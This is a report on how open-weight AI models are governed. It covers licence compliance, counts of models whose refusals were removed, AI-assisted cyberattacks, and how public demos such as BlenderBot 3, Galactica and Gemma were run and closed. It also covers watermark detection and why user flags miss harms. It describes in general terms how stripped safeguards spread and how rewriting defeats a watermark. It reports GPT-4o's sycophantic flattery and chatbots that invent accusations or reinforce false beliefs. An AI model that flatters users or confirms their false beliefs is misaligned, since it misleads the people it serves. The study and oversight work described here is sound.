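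This is better evidence of non-compliance than a changed label because it concerns working products, but it covers only products that were listed in a public directory and whose underlying model the researchers could identify. The figure also implies that the researchers had not established a breach for up to three-quarters of the models. Some of those models probably had permissive licences, which allow people to build an erotic chatbot or a hacking tool, so a product may be harmful or illegal without breaking its model's licence.

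### Models that no longer refuse

Many people share open-weight models whose refusals they or others have removed. Two teams have counted these models, with different definitions.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored. But their definition included models that had never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer had released without any moderation. Most people who downloaded it probably just wanted a good small model.

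10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers only models whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed, along with related files. From January 2024 to early March 2026, the company found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies that are easier to run on a home computer. The rest were mixtures of several models and datasets for removing safeguards. The two teams counted different things, so their totals can't be used to tell whether the number of such models grew between the studies.

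According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. The altered models that 10a Labs found made up less than 0.5% of these.

Removing an altered model from the website may achieve little. Other people had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, usually under different accounts and sometimes on other websites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models in their 2025 count had spread to five other platforms.

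10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended these models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It considered the rest ambiguous because people could use them for good or bad purposes. The search did not measure how many people used the applications or whether anyone was harmed.

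Not every altered model breaches the original model's terms. Roughly 30% of the repositories were derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which have an Apache 2.0 licence that lets people modify them freely. Counting altered models therefore measures how easily safeguards can be removed and how much demand there is for models without them. Counting breaches would also require comparing what people did with the licence of each original model.

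### Attacks with open models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its officials said that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, some of which caused outages or let attackers into their systems.

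In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that most groups of attackers would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

Open models clearly play some part in these attacks, but the reports of the warning do not distinguish attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) still described hackers as more likely to use Claude than open-source models. This may have changed by November, as better open models had come out by then.

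The warning also doesn't imply that open models gave attackers new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quoted the agency as saying that the tools offered "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Those changes can still do a great deal of damage, because an attacker who can cheaply try every organisation will find more of those that have neglected basic security.

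Licence terms have little influence on people like these. Johnson quoted Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that the safeguards of older models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were easy to overcome. An attacker who used DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT licence, might not break any licence term. Using a model with behavioural-use clauses would breach its licence, but the attacker would already be risking prison for the attack.

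### Whether the terms deter anyone

These cases show that terms do not stop determined users, but they can't be used to estimate how many other people the terms deterred, because someone who decides against a forbidden use leaves no evidence.

Suppose investigators find 20 companies selling products based on a research-only model. Perhaps 40 companies wanted to sell such a product, the licence deterred none of them, and investigators found half. Or perhaps 1,000 wanted to, and the licence deterred 960. The investigators would see the same 20 products in both cases, yet the licence would have been useless in the first and very effective in the second. (These numbers are invented.)

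To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare similar people who had access to similar models under different terms. There are several ways to attempt this:

- **Random assignment.** A developer that requires registration could show half of the applicants a list of forbidden uses and make them acknowledge it, while the others saw only a link to the licence. Researchers could then compare what the two groups published, and survey both anonymously.
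- **Licence changes.** When a developer changes the terms of an existing model or dataset, researchers could compare how people used it before and after. They would also need a similar model whose terms stayed the same, to allow for general trends. Ai2's change to Dolma's licence and the repeated changes to Stable Diffusion's are possible cases.
- **Records of decisions.** Researchers could ask companies which models they had rejected because of the licence, and what they used instead.

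A randomised trial would give the strongest evidence about cause, but it would test only the effect of showing people the rules, since both groups would be under the same licence. People shown the rules may also break them and hide it, so that visible breaches fall while actual breaches do not. An anonymous survey would help reveal hidden breaches by ordinary users, but criminals are unlikely to answer it honestly.

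Comparing use before and after a licence change avoids some of these difficulties, but developers often change a licence when they release a new version, so a rise in commercial use could be due to either the looser terms or the better model. Company records would help in judging research-only and non-commercial licences, but they would not cover misuse by individuals.

Simple comparisons of existing counts can mislead. According to 10a Labs, Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the repositories with safeguards removed, although Meta attaches a use policy to Llama and most Qwen models are under Apache 2.0. Comparing these shares would be a fair test of whether Meta's policy made a difference only if about the same number of people had used both, for the same length of time and with the same aims. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of the new repositories in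 early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and attributed the shift to the models' availability.

Neither Jewitt and colleagues nor 10a Labs set out to measure deterrence, and their studies include no comparison of this kind. The two studies by Lin and colleagues describe misuse that occurred but do not estimate how much would have occurred under other terms.

Terms change what some people do. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* kept five altered models private because of Google's use policy. This may have prevented some misuse, although comparable models were already public. Dolma's first licence, however, hindered legitimate research. Both cases involved researchers who were trying to follow the rules, and such people are the most likely to report that a licence changed their plans.

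## Running a public demo and deciding when to close it

A hosted demo lets a developer see how people use its model, which is rarely possible once they have downloaded the weights. But a demo also puts an unfinished model in front of people who may not realise it is unfinished.

### What a demo is for, and who bears the risk

*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) lists developers' usual reasons for running a demo: to show what a new model can do, collect conversations and ratings to improve it, discover safety failures and unexpected uses, and compare versions.

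Finding safety failures requires people who will try to provoke them, while learning about ordinary use requires a large number of people using the model as they normally would. A developer that mainly wants to find failures could invite a few hundred testers and never open the demo to everyone.

Visitors to a demo may read something offensive, believe something false or type in private information. A consent screen can warn them of these risks, but it can't protect people who never visit, such as someone the model falsely accuses of a crime or someone who receives spam that a visitor used the model to write.

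### BlenderBot 3, layer by layer

Meta launched the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. It could search the web and remember what a user had told it. Its largest version was a fine-tuned OPT-175B. The table lists the layers of a demo in order, with Meta's choices as described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

| Layer | In BlenderBot 3 | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Age and consent screen | Admitted only adults in the United States who agreed to the terms | Prove a visitor's age |
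| Terms | Let Meta release selected chats for research | Stop a visitor who ignores them |
| Input filter | A classifier and a keyword list checked the visitor's message | Recognise every harmful request in innocent wording |
| Model | Extra training on how to recover after an offensive remark | Guarantee a safe or true answer |
| Output filter | The same two checks, applied to the answer | Catch a false statement in polite words |
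| Watermark | None in the published description | Identify short or heavily rewritten text |
| Logging | Recorded a chat unless the visitor unticked a box | Show what happened in unrecorded chats |
| Flag button | Thumbs up, or thumbs down with a reason | Catch a false answer that the visitor believes |
| Off switch | No closing conditions in the published description | Reach copies of the weights |

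The terms allowed Meta to share conversations after removing identifying details, whereas the Alpaca team could not release its demo's queries. The option to leave a chat unrecorded protects privacy, but people misusing the demo can also choose it.

According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), visitors also had to accept that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. The second condition is awkward in a demo meant to expose faults, because a careful tester would have to break it. A better rule would let people provoke bad answers if they report them.

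The classifier was a separate model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe in the context of the conversation so far. Meta had trained it on toxic comments and on conversations in which people tried to trick chatbots into behaving badly. If either the classifier or the keyword list flagged the visitor's message or the chatbot's draft answer, the demo changed the subject instead. It used separate prepared replies for self-harm and for medical topics such as covid.

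Shuster and colleagues chose a separate safety classifier instead of training safety into the model because their tests suggested that the classifier was safer and kept the chatbot just as engaging. But the classifier was separate from the model, so it protected only people who used the demo.

A sudden change of subject can also look like a fault. Behrooz and colleagues, who tested the interface with 40 people, recommend adding messages that clearly come from the system rather than the chatbot. One such message told users when the classifier had stopped an unsafe topic.

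They also recommend subtle human touches, which seems less wise for an unreliable model. Half of their participants saw a simple drawn face beside the chat. This group rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 in the other group. The groups were small, but the result suggests a friendly design can lead people to credit a model with abilities it doesn't have.

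Visitors who clicked the thumbs-down could choose from five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. BlenderBot 3 then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Some people did not want to interrupt a conversation to rate it, so Behrooz and colleagues suggest showing the buttons more prominently between topics.

### The first weekend

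Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 US election. CNN got similar results, which Thorbecke described in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*. In CNN's conversations, the chatbot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that it was human and had a wife.

A filter for toxic language isn't designed to catch false claims, whether they are about an election or a capital city. It can also miss an antisemitic stereotype expressed in polite words.

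Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on Monday 8 August. She called the offensive answers "painful" to see but argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots and closing the gap between research systems and products. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. In its announcement, Meta also argued that researchers could not predict or simulate every conversation, and that paid testers did not reflect the diversity of real users.

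This is a good argument for testing a model with many kinds of people, but a weaker one for admitting every adult in the country at once, since Meta could have started with a smaller group and expanded it. The first weekend's worst answers concerned obvious subjects that a small team could have tested before the launch. Shuster and colleagues had published examples of conversations that got past the filter.

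The main advantage of a demo is that it shows how often a known fault occurs in ordinary use. In this case, visitors flagged roughly one answer in a thousand as inappropriate. But a low rate can still produce many bad answers, and one seriously offensive answer is enough for a news story. If one in a thousand of those 70,000 conversations had included something that offensive, there would have been 70 of them in four days.

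Meyer (2022) pointed out in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that limiting the demo to the United States probably spared Meta legal trouble in countries such as Germany, which has strict laws on Holocaust denial. The limit also meant that Meta gathered feedback only from Americans, which could bias later versions of the chatbot.

### How a watermark works

Alpaca's demo used a watermarking method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes how the program picks from them:

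1. The program uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It then picks the next token in the usual way.

Readers don't notice, because there is usually a suitable green word. When only one continuation makes sense, as in much computer code or a well-known quotation, the bonus rarely changes which word is chosen, so the watermark is weaker.

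A detector repeats the split for each token of a suspicious text and counts the green tokens. It needs the rule for making the split but not the model. In text that a person wrote, about half the tokens should be green by chance, so the expected number in a text of *T* tokens is *T*/2. The standard deviation, a measure of normal variation, is √(*T*/4).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 140 are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the count is above the expected number:

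z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

An unmarked text would reach this score only about once in 130 million times, so the text almost certainly carries the watermark.

Rewriting weakens the watermark because a replacement word has only an even chance of being green. One edit can affect two tokens, since it also changes the split for the next one. If somebody rewrites enough to randomise half of the 200 tokens, about 70 of the untouched tokens and 50 of the randomised ones will be green, for a total of 120 and z ≈ 2.8. A detector with a cut-off of 4, which keeps false alarms to about three in 100,000, would miss the watermark.

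The detector works better on longer texts. With the same amount of rewriting, a text of 800 tokens would have about 480 green ones, which brings z back to 5.7. A post of 20 tokens with 14 green has the original 70% share, but its z is only 1.8. The method is therefore much better at identifying a long essay copied straight from a demo than at identifying short spam messages.

The watermark also depends on the program that picks the tokens. It isn't in the weights, so a person who downloads the model can run it with a program that doesn't add the watermark.

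### Galactica

Meta unveiled Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. The training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta promoted the model as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Visitors to the demo found that Galactica also wrote convincing nonsense, some of it highly offensive. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

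Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had done this "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She thought Meta had misjudged people's expectations, because many mistook a research project for a product that would write their papers. Meta had also released Galactica without a guide to responsible use.

Ross Taylor, who led the research, blamed the launch itself. In a statement that Willison (2023) quoted, Taylor said an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". The team relied on visitors' good faith and four warnings about invented facts. They wanted to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about other subjects.

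In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the model's temperature setting so that it chose less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. The demo also had a word filter, which itself caused offence by blocking words that were harmless in context. Taylor hinted at undisclosed reasons for the closure, so Pineau's explanation may be incomplete.

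The Galactica models stayed available after Meta closed the demo. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that researchers would have to ask for them, but The Conversation noted later that month that anyone could still use the code. The weights of the largest version are still on its Hugging Face page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*.

That page also had a widget for trying the model. The edit history in Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that Hugging Face staff disabled the widget on 18 November, the day after Meta paused its own demo. A developer should therefore keep a list of every place where the public can use a hosted copy, including other companies' websites.

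Meta may have closed Galactica's demo partly because of what it had promised. It had presented BlenderBot 3 as a system for research and entertainment, but Galactica as a help with scientific work, where a false citation matters much more. Errors alone don't explain the closure, since Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 open after its first weekend, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had a similar tendency to invent facts, two weeks after Galactica's withdrawal.

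The reaction also influenced Meta's next release. When somebody asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, pointed to the hostility toward Galactica.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight models that developers can build into their own products. In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), Gemma placed the events in a 1987 election campaign, although Blackburn's campaign was in 1998, and its links to news stories led to error pages or unrelated articles.

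Google announced on the night of Friday 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models and building applications. This was only hours after the letter came out, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio*. The announcement did not mention the letter. It said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that this was never its purpose.

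Stating a demo's purpose does little if the page looks like any other chatbot. Google described Gemma as "built specifically for the developer and research community", according to *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025). But VentureBeat pointed out that AI Studio is friendlier to beginners than Google's other developer platform, so people outside the intended audience could easily use the model there.

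Google already knew about this kind of fault. At a recent Senate hearing, Blackburn had raised a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over similar false accusations from Google's models, and a Google vice-president had replied that hallucinations were a known issue. The timing suggests that Google acted because a senator had complained publicly about a false claim against herself. People with less influence can suffer the same harm, and they need developers to respond to ordinary reports.

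Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API after its removal from AI Studio, and the weights remained available. The closure mainly affected people who wanted to try Gemma without writing code.

### Setting the conditions for closure beforehand

Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published conditions for closing these demos in advance. Without them, a team has to decide under pressure, and may react to the most embarrassing screenshot instead of the most serious harm. The cases suggest five conditions that a team could write down before opening a demo:

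| Condition | How the team would find out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a serious false accusation against a real person, reveals private information or gives substantial help with a dangerous act | A staff member confirms a flag or complaint | Pause at once, and reopen only after testing a fix |
| Harmful answers get past the filters more often than a set limit | Staff read a random sample of recorded answers every day | Tighten the filters, and close if the rate stays above the limit after a set time |
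| Many visitors rely on the model for something it cannot do | The same sample shows what people ask | Change the page or admit only invited users, and close if that fails |
| Staff cannot keep up with the flags | The oldest unread serious flag passes a set age | Admit fewer visitors, or pause |
| The demo has served its purpose or used up its budget | It reaches a target number of conversations, a spending limit or an end date | Close, and publish what the team learned |

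The first condition would have covered Blackburn's complaint no matter who made it. The third condition fits Galactica and Google's stated reason for removing Gemma. Stanford closed Alpaca's demo after eight days, and the reasons it gave fit the second and fifth conditions.

A limit on the rate of harmful answers is useful only if staff read enough answers to test it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no harmful ones. Reading 100 clean answers would show only that the rate is probably below 3%. A small team may do better to admit fewer visitors so that it can read a larger share of their conversations.

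Someone also needs the authority to pause the demo at any hour without a meeting. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on a Friday, and Google announced Gemma's removal on a Friday night. The team should name this person and test the off switch before the launch.

Closing a demo can also interrupt researchers halfway through an experiment, and people without a local copy of the model lose access. Except in an emergency, a developer could close the public page first and give approved researchers a few more weeks to finish, much as Google kept Gemma's API running.

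### What closure cannot undo

After a demo closes, its old answers remain in screenshots, social media posts and any datasets that visitors collected. If the weights are public, people can also keep generating new answers elsewhere. In a second letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn argued that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications, so removing it from AI Studio had not contained the model.

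Blackburn also reported that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. One answer doesn't establish how reliable Gemini is, but the comparison suggests that Google could have better protected visitors to its own website. It could not have ensured the same protection in other people's applications. Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down until it can control them, but Google can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded.

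Closing the demo can leave the developer knowing less, because some visitors will move to copies on other websites, where the developer can't read the flags and there may be no filter. Closing it still protects casual visitors who wouldn't look for another copy, and it stops the developer from serving the harmful answers itself.

A developer that runs a demo before publishing the model's weights can use what it learns from visitors to decide whether to publish them. It can wait until the demo has run for a set period in which the model has met none of the safety conditions for closure. Meta published the weights of BlenderBot 3's smaller versions alongside the demo, so nothing it learned from visitors could affect the decision to publish them.

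## What user flags catch and what they miss

Data from BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, suggest that visitors to a demo flag very few of the harmful answers they see. A developer who receives very few such flags in a month-long demo could reasonably decide that the weights are safe to publish only if visitors had flagged most of the harmful answers they saw.

Flags are a kind of detector, and two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are bad. Recall is the share of bad answers that users flag. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are bad, and users flag ten answers, of which five are bad. Precision is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and recall is 5 out of 20, or 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

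A developer can measure precision by reading the flagged answers. To measure recall, someone also has to read a sample of the answers that nobody flagged, which takes much more work.

### The BlenderBot 3 figures

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta (2023) analysed conversations with the chatbot BlenderBot 3 from 5 August to 17 November 2022. The chatbot sent 2,762,243 messages in these conversations. About 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, and users flagged about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate.

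The researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 messages, nearly half of them the chatbot's. Three people rated each message, and the majority decided. They judged 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, roughly ten times the share that users had flagged. Recall follows in four steps:

1. If the sample was typical, about 30,400 of the chatbot's messages were inappropriate (1.1% of 2,762,243).
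2. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate.
3. The raters checked all 2,272 and called 45.8% of them good, which leaves about 1,230.
4. 1,230 is about 4% of 30,400.

The "inappropriate" flag therefore had a precision of at most 54% and a recall of at most about 4%. Both are upper limits because the raters may have called some of the 1,230 messages bad for another reason, such as making no sense.

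The same calculation works for every kind of thumbs-down. For the last three reasons in the table, the raters checked only a sample of the flagged messages.

| User's reason | Messages flagged | Share that raters called bad | Bad messages found (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% | 1,230 |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% | 13,300 |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% | 12,500 |
| Other | 5,195 | 29.5% | 1,530 |
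| All | 55,798 | 51% | 28,600 |

The raters called 16.9% of the chatbot's messages bad in some way, which would be about 467,000 in total. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 6% of those, so user flags had low recall for bad messages in general, not just offensive ones.

These estimates are rough. The raters' sample contained only about 70 inappropriate messages, a rate of 1.1%, so the true rate could easily be from 0.8% to 1.4%. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent: a flag rate of 0.1007% implies about 2,780 flags, not 2,272. But even with 2,780 flags and a true rate of 0.8%, recall is below 7%.

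Other limitations are harder to quantify. The raters were reading strangers' conversations, and Xu and colleagues noted that people often disagree about what makes a reply bad. Some users may also have given an offensive message a thumbs-down but chosen a different reason. Every message had passed the demo's safety filter, so the 4% applies to offensive messages that the filter missed. Users might have been more likely to flag more blatant ones.

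Flags were still a good way to find examples. Someone reading BlenderBot 3's messages at random would have found about one inappropriate message in 90, whereas about half of the messages flagged as inappropriate were bad in some way. A small team with limited time should read the flagged answers first, but it should not use the number of flags to estimate how often the model gives bad answers.

### Why a low flag rate is not a low harm rate

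Meta came close to treating the flag rate as a measure of safety. After the demo's first weekend, it reported that users had flagged 0.11% of answers as inappropriate. The launch announcement from Shuster and colleagues had given 0.16%, described the public demo as the "most stringent safety test", and discussed how to narrow the gap to "an ideal 0.0 percent". But a developer could also reach 0.0% by removing the flag button, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer inappropriate answers.

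The three quantities are related as follows:

flag rate = harm rate × recall ÷ precision

For BlenderBot 3, this gives 1.1% × 4% ÷ 54%, or about 0.08%, which matches 2,272 flags in 2.76 million messages. A developer can't tell from the flag rate alone how often a model gives harmful answers. With a precision of 50%, a flag rate of 0.1% could mean that 0.1% of answers are harmful and users flag half of them, or that 5% are harmful and users flag one in a hundred.

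Recall can also differ between groups of users of the same model. Xu and colleagues called a conversation "adversarial" if the demo's safety classifier marked more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, and "standard" otherwise. They acknowledged that the 5% threshold was fairly arbitrary.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Chatbot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
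| Chatbot messages that raters judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Highest recall consistent with these figures | 9% | 2% |

Users in both groups flagged messages at almost the same rate, but raters found four times as many inappropriate messages in the adversarial group. This is most likely because many people in that group were trying to get an offensive answer and had no reason to complain when they succeeded. They also used the other feedback buttons less, so some may not have been interested in giving feedback.

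The mix of users can change quickly. Before the launch, Meta tested the demo on a small group of people who came through an advertisement, and far fewer conversations were adversarial than after it. After the press coverage, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. A low flag rate in a small trial may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen after a public launch.

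### How often people give feedback

More recent data suggest that feedback can be even rarer than it was with BlenderBot 3, whose users rated about 4% of messages. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an AI assistant for nine weeks. The programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Users expressed their feelings more often in their next message than by clicking a flag. A language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and it was nearly always negative. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. A developer that keeps conversation records can therefore find many more complaints by searching the text than by counting clicks.

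Many users don't complain in words either. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They counted a wide range of failures, including answers that missed what the user wanted, and found at least one in 63% of conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

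The 79% is high partly because most conversations consisted of one question and one answer, so the user wrote nothing afterwards that could have contained a complaint. In longer conversations the figure was 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people don't mention a failure when they continue the conversation.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most failures were still "invisible", but that was nearly inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, as it suggests that a developer now has to read more conversations to find each fault.

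People give much more feedback when a website asks for it. The French government runs compar:IA, where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, reported more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a later release with 641,277 turns and about 208,000 reactions, roughly one for every three turns.

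compar:IA reveals the models' names only after visitors have given feedback, which gives them a reason to do so. Schools and universities also use it widely, so some students may have voted because a teacher asked them to. The votes record which answer people preferred, not whether either was harmful, so they can't replace flags. But a research demo could also prompt visitors for feedback, by picking one answer in fifty at random and asking whether anything in it was false or harmful. This would help catch faults that people notice but don't bother to report.

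### Who reports, and what they notice

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited participants through social media, online forums and a paid-survey website, where they screened for people who had given feedback. The survey gives some idea of who gives feedback and why, but it can't show how common feedback is because of how participants were recruited.

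More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to have added a written comment to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Faults that mainly affect older or less technical people may therefore produce fewer reports.

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the reasons listed. OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT, so a general request does not seem to be enough to prompt them. The buttons may have encouraged people to think about quality instead of harm.

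Some obstacles to feedback would be easy to remove. Of the 78 respondents who gave a reason for not sending feedback, 27 had not known they could. Only 17 of the 152 who wrote comments had received follow-up from OpenAI, though most of the 17 were satisfied with it. Meanwhile, 103 respondents had shared their views of ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on Twitter, while only ten had contacted OpenAI directly. A developer that reads only its own flags will miss what users say in public.

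Public posts are also mostly about whether the model works. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted the problems that Reddit users described with seven chatbots into categories from NIST, the US standards agency. The largest category by far was "valid and reliable", which includes invented facts. Reddit users could post only about invented facts that somebody had caught, so this doesn't show that users are good at noticing them.

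When users do notice a fault, they may give the developer information that would be hard to get any other way. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and inserted errors, such as swapping cause and effect. They had other models revise the answers, with and without a complaint about the error. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% with it and 86% without it.

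They then took the 205 cases in which the larger model had fixed the error only when given the complaint, and asked an AI judge to compare its revisions with and without the complaint. The judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. A developer that relies on AI graders instead of reading complaints may therefore miss faults that users have found.

An AI model with access to the exact error wrote the complaints in this test. Real complaints are less reliable. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints from real conversations, a model classified only 48% as relevant to anyone asking the same question. Many of the others were personal preferences, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. The 48% figure is close to the 51% precision of BlenderBot 3's thumbs-downs, although the two measure different things.

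### Faults that users find together

Each flag comes from one person, but users have also uncovered serious faults by comparing what they saw. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens. Somebody notices odd behaviour in ordinary use and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. If things go well, the company then fixes the fault.

One example is Twitter's tool for cropping photographs. A white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the researcher. Other users then tried their own photographs and posted the results, some of which counted against the suspicion of racial bias. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it, but people used it in ways the company had not anticipated.

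Professional testers can also lack the background to know where to look. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from a program that described images. The team learned only after release, from users, that the program called mosques and synagogues "churches".

This kind of testing works only when people can show each other the fault. Twitter's previews were public, so anyone could repeat the test with another pair of faces. But a chatbot's answers are usually private, and a thumbs-down goes only to the developer. If a model gave women worse advice than men about what salary to ask for, each user would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT's feedback buttons discourage users from discussing problems with each other. A developer could help by publishing some flagged answers, with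 the users' permission, so that others can try to reproduce them.

In April 2025, users collectively found a fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and the new version was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished introducing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

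Thumbs ratings did not reveal the flattery before the launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It had also begun training the model partly on thumbs ratings, which probably made the flattery worse.

The public reaction was much clearer. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after users described the flattery, and Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI listed user feedback among the things it monitored that weekend, but did not say how much the public complaints mattered compared with its own data.

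This fault was unusually easy to report. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a large share of them could see the change. Anyone could test for it by typing in a bad idea, and a screenshot of the gushing reply needed no explanation. A fault in a research demo with a few thousand visitors has far fewer chances to become this obvious.

A rarer form of the same fault can easily go unreported. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-ups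 than average.

People who rate conversations are not typical of all users, so this result may not hold for everyone. But Sharma and colleagues also found a few cases in which people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, and most of these people still held those beliefs. People who are sure the model was right have no reason to flag its answer.

### Harms that rarely get flagged

Plausible falsehoods are the most common errors that user flags miss. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and judged 21.6% to 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. The study used models that are now outdated and did not test whether patients would have spotted the problems. But patients ask such questions because they don't know the answers, so it is hard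 for them to flag mistakes. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness, since a programmer may be happy with code that is subtly wrong.

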